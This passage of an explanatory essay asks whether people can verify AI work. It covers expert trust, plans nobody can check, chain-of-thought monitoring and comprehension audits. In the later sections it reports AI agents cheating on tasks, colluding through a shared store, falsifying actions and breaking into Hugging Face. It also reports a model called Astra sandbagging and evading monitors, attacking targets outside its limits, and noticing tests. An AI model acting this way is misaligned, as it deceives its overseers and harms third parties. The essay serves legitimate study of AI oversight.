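Drugs meet the last condition automatically, since ether acts the same way in a trial as in an ordinary operation. Other products can fail it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests lasted. American authorities said in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the same kind of test would not have revealed this.

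An AI that only reads X-rays can meet all four conditions if doctors keep checking its answers against what later happens to patients, but a system that makes long-term plans and can detect when people are testing it could fail all of them.

### The second hose

Most purchases get much less testing than a drug. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. He claims that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice the flaw when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it.

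His main example is a portable air conditioner with one hose. The machine takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out through the hose. Hot air from outdoors then leaks in around doors and windows to replace what left. The buyer feels the cold air at the front and doesn't notice the leak. Christiano, who debated the example with Wentworth, estimated the share of the cooling that this wastes as

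(*T*outside − *T*inside) / (*T*exhaust − *T*inside).

The numerator measures the heat that the leaking air brings in, and the denominator measures the heat that the same amount of exhaust air takes out. If it is 30°C outside and 20°C inside, and the exhaust is at 45°C, the waste is 10/25, or 40%. A second hose avoids this waste by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away, so it would increase useful cooling from 60% to 100%, a gain of two-thirds.

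On a hot day, the machine would waste far more than is suggested by the official American efficiency rating, which buyers could use instead of doing this calculation. According to *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth's plan for a test of his own machine, the rating gives 80% of its weight to conditions in which the air outdoors is only 1.6°C warmer than the room. In the example above, that difference would reduce the waste to about 6%.

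*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) describes a test in which Wentworth attached a second hose, made of cardboard, to an air conditioner and measured temperatures with a dozen thermometers. He had predicted that the temperature difference between the room and outdoors would be at least 50% larger with two hoses than with one, and most likely 100% larger. Christiano had predicted that it would be 33–43% larger.

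| Fan speed | Room cooler than outdoors, one hose | Room cooler than outdoors, two hoses | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both predictions were wrong. However, the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool, so the air conditioner did not cause much of the measured difference. Wentworth then used the room's temperature with the machine off as the baseline, and found that at high fan speed one hose had cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F. He concluded that the second hose roughly doubles performance, but warned that he had chosen this analysis after seeing the data.

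Another correction, subtracting 13.1°F from each figure in the table, gives a smaller improvement of 28% at low speed and 63% at high speed. This method would be better if the room's temperature depended mostly on outdoor air, and Wentworth's would be better if it depended mostly on the neighbouring rooms. He thought a second hose would add at most $20 to a machine that costs $300–500, and would be worth it unless the improvement was well below 30%. The second hose is therefore probably worth buying, but less obviously so than he suggests.

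A commenter who had designed consumer products pointed out that shops sell two-hose models, and that many people still choose the cheaper one-hose kind. The one-hose machine also worked, cooling the room to about 66–68°F when it was about 86°F outside. Another commenter had the opposite experience to Wentworth's when researching popular products, and usually found clever features that no buyer would have thought of.

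The example supports Wentworth insofar as most buyers would miss this flaw, the official rating understates it, and even an owner with a dozen thermometers couldn't say how large it was. But the flaw only wastes some electricity and makes the buyer less comfortable. Air conditioners meet the conditions for safe use quite well even when they are badly designed, so the example doesn't show that it is dangerous to buy things one can't evaluate.

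### Easier to check and easy to check

Wentworth expects the same trouble when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems. The work would have important flaws that nobody noticed, because the people who ordered it don't know exactly what they want or what to look for. He contrasts this with the view of Christiano, who wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Christiano based this claim on practical experience and gave no further argument.

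Wentworth thinks Christiano's underlying belief is that checking is generally easy, and he traces many of Christiano's other opinions to it. If checking were easy, people could safely delegate research to AI. Large organisations would also mostly serve their customers well. Users would already have noticed bad algorithms, so AI systems would find few big improvements left to make and progress would be fairly smooth. Wentworth puts the probability that checking is generally easy at approximately zero, though he thinks delegating most safety research to AI might still work.

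Several commenters replied that this is not what Christiano believes. They noted, among other things, that he finds it hard to judge whether someone is good at a job. Christiano's 2022 post supports them, since it shows that he does not think checking is easy. One of the ten difficulties for AI safety listed at the end of the post is that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways that people could not recognise even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time.

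It is easy to confuse the claim that checking work is easier than producing it with the claim that a particular overseer can check it. Suppose one engineer needs 10,000 hours to design a bridge and another needs 500 to check the design. Checking is 20 times faster, but a town official with one free afternoon still can't do it. If a superhuman AI produced a design that would have taken people ten million hours, checking it at the same ratio would take 500,000.

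Because checking work is easier than producing it, the town gets a better bridge by hiring the engineer than by designing its own, but that doesn't make the bridge safe to cross. One commenter argued that the comparison between getting help and working alone is still what matters for AI. If developers are going to build ever more capable systems anyway, they can ask one generation to help make the next one safe. Its help improves their chances if it is on their side, and if it is already hostile, human research alone would probably not have saved them.

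This argument doesn't cover a well-meaning system that makes mistakes neither it nor its users notice. It also assumes further progress. Developers who could slow down would need to know whether the checks are good enough for them to continue, and the commenter agreed that the difficulty of checking matters for that decision.

Wentworth argued that one hard-to-check property is enough to cause a problem if people's survival depends on it, even if most important properties are easy to check. His candidates were whether a system is strategically deceiving people, whether it is building a successor, and the ontology problem of whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations as people's do.

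A flaw can also be easier to confirm than to find. An expert may take months to find a security hole in a large program, but can usually demonstrate it to a colleague in minutes. Defenders of delegation therefore hope to use AI systems to find each other's mistakes. A critic replied, correctly, that users want to know that no holes remain, which no number of repairs can establish. But people accept bridges and aeroplanes without such a guarantee, because earlier ones have mostly stayed up, and this is the kind of evidence that trials provide.

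How much people can delegate therefore depends on the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith argues that some safety research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, and he is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as machine proofs. For example, people can run an experiment to check an AI's claim that a new training method makes models lie less in a certain test, but somebody has to judge the AI's argument that the test measures honesty.

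### Choosing between experts

People already face this problem when two doctors or two economists disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could have good reason to believe one expert over another without learning the subject. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments against each other, the opinions of other experts, qualifications and other appraisals of their expertise, signs of self-interest or bias, and track records.

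Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. He argued that laypeople can sometimes judge them, even though this requires knowing which of the expert's past claims were true, because a claim that is impossible for a layperson to check at one time can be easy to check at another. Most people can't verify an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur on a certain date many years from now, but anyone alive on that date can look at the sky. After enough correct predictions, laypeople have good reason to trust the astronomer on eclipses even if they can't follow the calculations.

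The other kinds of evidence are less reliable. Agreement among a hundred experts adds almost nothing to the first one's opinion if the rest only repeat it, as a guru's followers do. A layperson who can't follow the experts' arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. But Goldman warned that a quick and fluent reply may reflect coaching rather than knowledge. Such a reply would be very weak evidence of knowledge in current AI systems, which can produce a long and fluent one almost instantly.

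A superhuman system is hard to judge by qualifications, because no examiner would be as good at the subject as the system is. Its interests are also hard to check. A patient can ask whether a doctor owns shares in the company that makes the drug, but an AI's aims result from training and nobody can look them up.

Even an excellent track record is mainly evidence of competence. For decades the American financier Bernard Madoff reported steady profits to his clients and paid them promptly when they asked for money. He had invented the profits and was paying clients with other clients' deposits. The fraud collapsed in December 2008, when too many clients asked for their money at once. Those who relied on his record had checked the only outcomes they could see, which Madoff had arranged to keep their trust. An AI with the goal of gaining more responsibility would have a similar reason to do good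 work until it was given that responsibility.

### Plans that nobody can check

Some decisions have no track record because people can make them only once. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the most important use of a powerful AI would be a decision of this kind:

1. Somebody has to prevent everyone else from building an AI that kills people. Yudkowsky calls an action that achieves this a pivotal act.
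2. If people already knew how to do this, they wouldn't need the AI. The AI's plan must therefore depend on something it knows and they don't.
3. Without that knowledge, people can't work out all of the plan's results.
4. They therefore can't make sure it is safe before they carry it out.

The third step is the weakest. People may be able to test a fact they didn't know once the AI has told them, much as the grandmasters came to appreciate AlphaZero's ideas after failing to find them. The step also requires too much, since nobody knows all the results of any large plan. A government that builds a railway wants to know that it won't bankrupt the country, but doesn't need to know which villages will grow.

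Yudkowsky anticipates this, noting that people could not get such a guarantee even from an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. That is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because the main obstacle is now the adviser's hostility, which superior knowledge makes worse. An honest AI could point out the parts of its plan that people would most want to reject, but a hostile one would hide them.

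Eight safety researchers at DeepMind gave their views on Yudkowsky's full list of arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They largely accepted that a powerful AI would consider options that people can't foresee. The claim that people could never check a decisive plan was among the most divisive. One rejected it because checking a plan is easier than producing one, and another because it assumes a single pivotal act. A third thought people might judge a plan by its reasoning when they can't predict its consequences.

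Christiano also objects to the pivotal act. He expects AI systems to reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, such as safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, none of which has to be decisive. Systems would carry out large projects by combining smaller tasks, each with quick feedback, and developers would keep training them as their abilities gradually increased. Rohin Shah, who leads advanced AI safety work at Google DeepMind, took a similar position in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He accepted some risk at the point where systems become able to take over, but thought researchers could already practise overseeing superhuman systems and improve by trial and error.

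Small steps turn one unrepeatable gamble into a series of trials with limited harm and visible results. This reply is strong when each step can be judged separately, but weaker when the harm comes from the combination. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that nobody can test until it is finished. If each part has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, the chance that all hundred are sound is 37%, and after a failure the workers may not be able to tell which part caused it. He also thinks trial and error helps only with problems that people notice. Christiano's own list of difficulties includes actions whose bad effects stay hidden for years, until the world has become too complicated for people to judge them.

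Competing advisers might find such faults. Yudkowsky doubts this because sufficiently intelligent systems could make a deal. In his example, an AI that wants only staples designs nanotechnology, and an AI that wants only paperclips checks the design. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, and the checker can verify the commitment.

Christiano replies that developers don't have to appeal to the checker's interests. They can train many systems and keep those that raise convincing objections to other systems' proposals. He also doubts that early systems could verify each other's commitments by reading code, since their workings will be as messy to each other as they are to people. This is persuasive for systems not much more capable than people, but Yudkowsky's example is explicitly about more capable ones.

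Christiano also thought AI systems might become superhuman at research before they became superhuman at manipulating people, because developers would train them mainly for research. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems have already beaten expert debaters at written persuasion, so developers can't count on that order. Even an honest critic needs a judge who can follow its objection, and debate experiments have barely tested whether judges can.

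People could also refuse any plan that they still don't understand after a full explanation. Wentworth argued that checking can be harder than producing. His example was that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but a reader may be unable to tell whether someone else's tangled program does. A commenter replied that the reader can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Similarly, a government could reject an AI's plans for the power grid until its engineers can follow one.

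This rule could exclude some of the best plans, because they may have no explanation that people can follow. If hospitals had applied it to anaesthetics, they would still be operating on patients who were awake. Hospitals didn't need an explanation of ether because they could test it on one patient at a time. The rule makes more sense for a plan that people can't reverse or test on a small scale, because an explanation may be the only evidence they can get in advance. Governments that followed the rule would also have to worry about rivals that accepted stronger plans without understanding them.

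Refusal protects people only against plans that look doubtful. Wentworth replied to the commenter that an adversary would search for a program that seems certain to stop but doesn't. A hostile AI could likewise offer a plan with a clear, convincing and false explanation. The heart drugs of the 1980s came with such an explanation, though nobody intended to deceive, and doctors learned the truth by comparing patients who took the drugs with patients who didn't. People could not make that comparison for a plan that affects everyone at once.

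## Reading the reasoning of the AI models of 2026

A false explanation of a plan would be less dangerous if people could see how the AI had arrived at the plan. Reasoning models make this partly possible because they write a chain of thought, a long series of working notes mostly in ordinary English, before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another AI model, or much less often a person, reads these notes for signs that the reasoning model intends to do something its developers don't want.

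This makes ordinary language the shared ontology in current practice. A monitor needs no translation if the model reasons in words such as "permission", "test" and "cheat". But the method works only if the notes contain the thoughts that matter and somebody acts on them.

### Why the notes are informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons to expect the notes to be informative. First, transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, pass each word through a fixed number of layers, so they can do only a limited number of calculation steps before producing the next word. To solve a problem that needs more steps, they have to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do in long division. Second, models have been bad at leaving things out of their notes, even when told to.

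Developers can easily make a model's written reasoning less informative by training against what it says. If they punish a coding model whenever it writes "I'll just fake the test result", it may learn not to fake results, or it may only learn not to mention doing so. OpenAI therefore tries to reward only what the model achieves, without rewarding or punishing its reasoning. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explains that training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. He says that OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it.

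Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had early success using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, and look for cheating on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). This worked far better than watching only the model's actions, and it is a rare practical case of a weaker overseer catching a stronger system. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations, then recommended more work on the method but warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

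### Measurements of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. In some, researchers add a hint to a question, work out whether it changed the model's answers, and check whether the monitor reaches the same conclusion. In others, the model gets a programming task that it can pass only by cheating, and the monitor has to say whether the model cheated.

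The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter notes, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. Much of the difference, but not all, disappears when both models write at length. In one test, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its notes looked independent of that opinion.

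The system card also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its notes (OpenAI, notes of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in the UK institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time without notes | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
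| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated office tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Notes that mention a possible test, in the same tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The instructions in the first two rows are harmless, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI treats obedience to them as an early warning, since a model that can control its written reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The minutes in the third row are how long people need to solve the problem. The UK institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

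OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection. The model could then deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities without the monitors reliably catching it, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage exercises. Monitors that saw its actions as well as its notes were much better at detecting sabotage. Seeing its actions helps less with detecting deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one.

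However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning in innocent text. When the researchers had it secretly solve hard mathematics problems during a programming job, a monitor with full access always detected this. Misbehaviour that requires long thought therefore still seems visible.

The fall from 73 flags to 34 suggests that Astra behaves better than Sol, which is OpenAI's main argument for releasing it. But Astra is harder to monitor, so the monitor that raised the flags may have missed more of its misbehaviour. To explain the whole fall, the monitor would have to catch Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI found Astra's actions somewhat easier to judge than Sol's when the monitor couldn't see any notes.

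A suspicion of being tested is harder to rule out. The reduction was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned such a suspicion, but a model could have suspected a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long it could think. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour in its short study was not substantial evidence either way.

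Shared words don't guarantee good behaviour either. The UK institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with limits on what it was allowed to attack. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a sample of the exercises most likely to provoke such attacks, its notes always discussed what was within the limits, but it often went ahead anyway. The monitor and the model had the concept of a limit in common, and the model broke the limit. (Astra sometimes also noted that the targets might be simulated, so it might behave differently with real ones.)

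### Why OpenAI relies on the notes less

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
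- Models can do much more without writing any notes.

The table supports the last two. The first is plausible, but the published measurements don't test it separately. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's notes, and says that a change in the network's design doesn't explain the model's greater control over them. That control still grew during training, so developers can follow the rule against training on the notes and lose some of what the rule was meant to protect.

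Despite the essay's title, none of the three reasons involves alien concepts. A model that thought entirely in human concepts could also write less, choose its words carefully and work things out silently. The UK institute's finding that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with more unclear phrases, comes closest to a language problem. The institute could still generally understand the notes, and expected context to explain some of the phrases.

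### The Hugging Face incident

The notes were very useful after an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and each agent was supposed to work alone. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way, so many agents looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in a software store they all used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

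Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited notes. They could reconstruct which agent started the message board, which ones handed out work and why the agents attacked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

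The agents' notes and messages indicate that they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, though someone who saw only the break-in would probably guess that they wanted to steal answers. They had already found a way to compute the answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. The notes also show that agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group.

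The notes were more reliable than the record of what the agents did. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, which were all small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, even though the scorer they imagined could have read that too. One agent wrote in its notes that a falsification had worked.

The agents also developed their own vocabulary within days. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer improperly, since they thought the scorer would penalize it. The investigators found single messages hard to interpret, but with enough context they could work out what such words meant. These words referred to things people already understand, so they are much easier to interpret than words for concepts that people lack.

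The three investigators could not read millions of words in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any. OpenAI also set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for these terms and wanted a neutral body with full access and editorial independence.

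### Warnings that did not stop the attack

People had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw that models in testing could reach the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
- On 26 June, agents gained full control of the software store. The notes of the first one to do so plainly described other agents using it as a bulletin board.
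- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The evaluation continued.
- On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store two days later, which erased the messages, and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents began to leave messages in the new store. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

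In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the safeguards it uses for released products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, and that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own judgments, made in hindsight, but they fit what the investigators found in the notes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now examines its agents' reasoning much more closely.

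Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that monitoring offers little protection, because a monitor that detects misbehaviour well in single transcripts can still raise mostly false alarms across millions. Suppose 100 transcripts in a million show serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would score almost 0.99 in OpenAI's kind of test. It would raise 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only one alarm in eleven would be real. A security team that has just dismissed ten false alarms may well dismiss the next one too. This is a reason to rank alarms and combine them with other evidence, but it doesn't show that monitoring offers little protection. In July, hundreds of agents were discussing the same attack, which gave a monitor many chances to notice it.

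### The oversight gap

Chain-of-thought monitoring helps people see what an AI intends, but they also need to understand the work it produces. AI systems now produce much of the code and many of the experiments behind the next generation of models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight this research needs and how much it gets. It distinguishes both from oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools that an organisation could use. This distinction matters because an organisation may not use the capacity it has. If OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is right, the company had safeguards that would have caught the agents but wasn't using them in those experiments.

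Automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI systems leave extensive logs, and developers can monitor them constantly, which human employees would not accept. Automation could also give researchers more time for checking. But AI systems produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Some results may be hard to understand because they use new mathematics. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track, among other things, how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems try to subvert oversight, and how many serious defects reviewers miss.

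These measurements would not show when to stop, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a rule for that in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They argue that the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm people long before any of it is beyond an expert's understanding. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026. By Anthropic's definition, a person still approves work that Claude leads but doesn't have to understand it.

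### Comprehension audits

In a comprehension audit, independent experts test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. For example, suppose a team has AI agents run 300 experiments and adopts the training method that did best. The audit would go roughly as follows:

1. Auditors who already know the company's systems choose this piece of work, at random or because something suggests that nobody reviewed it properly.
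2. They study the code, the experiments and the records of decisions before they tell the team. The meeting follows soon afterwards, so that the team has no time to learn what it should have known already.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like an oral examination, they ask how the method works, why the team chose it and how it could fail. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers.
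4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person on the team must be able to answer.
5. After a failure, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures cost the whole unit its right to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases.

The team can appeal, but the restrictions usually stay in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work stops until it does. The proposal says a failure should not count against anyone's job performance, since people would otherwise have more reason to hide what they don't know.

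If a share *f* of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if *f* is 25%, 90 if it is 5%, and 459 if it is 1%. Random audits can therefore reveal that a laboratory has largely stopped understanding its own work. They would probably miss one dangerous project among hundreds of sound ones, so auditors would also have to look for warning signs.

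The standard requires the team to understand its design, code and process thoroughly, and is a little less strict about results. It doesn't require anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already knows. This exception is reasonable, because otherwise every team would fail, but it means a team could pass while its model used concepts nobody understood.

The audits would also stop some good work. A team would fail if an AI designed a training method that succeeded in every experiment but that no researcher could explain. A similar rule would have made hospitals give up ether, which doctors used without being able to explain how it worked. Losing some good methods may be justified in AI research, because a hidden flaw in a training method can pass into every model that a laboratory trains with it. Nobody has yet reported a trial of these audits, so it is unclear how often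 good teams would fail or how easily poor ones could pass by rehearsing.

### Can readable reasoning last?

Some researchers think developers can keep models' reasoning readable if they make readability a design requirement. Korbak recommends that developers measure monitorability and consider it when they train and release models. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse Astra's control over its notes. Since longer notes restored much of the lost monitorability, developers might also make models write more, though this would take more time and money. Pachocki hopes to combine the notes with monitors that read a network's internal activity directly.

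The opposite view is that more capable models will stop needing to write out their reasoning. Without doing so, OpenAI's Astra could solve mathematics problems almost nine times as long as Sol could. Another jump of the same size would bring the length to more than four hours, although one jump doesn't establish a trend. Korbak worries most that developers will switch to designs that do more of their reasoning in numbers, without putting it into words. Even a developer that wants to avoid them may find it hard if a rival gains an advantage by using them. *An Alien Mind*, Don't Worry About the Vase's response to Pachocki's essay, says that Pachocki published the essay quickly to prevent misunderstandings that could start a race towards such designs.

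At present both sides are partly right, because some kinds of misbehaviour take more reasoning than others. The attack on Hugging Face took days of planning and thousands of messages, and a model like Astra probably could not carry out anything similar without writing a lot down. Deliberately failing a test takes very little reasoning, and monitors already miss it. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, monitors will miss more kinds of misbehaviour. Design choices can slow this down, but the rule against training on the written reasoning has not been enough by itself.

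To preserve readable reasoning, a developer must also hold back a better model if its reasoning is harder to read. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in readability beyond a certain limit, which it has not published, unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It released Astra despite the decline, saying the model was better behaved than Sol.
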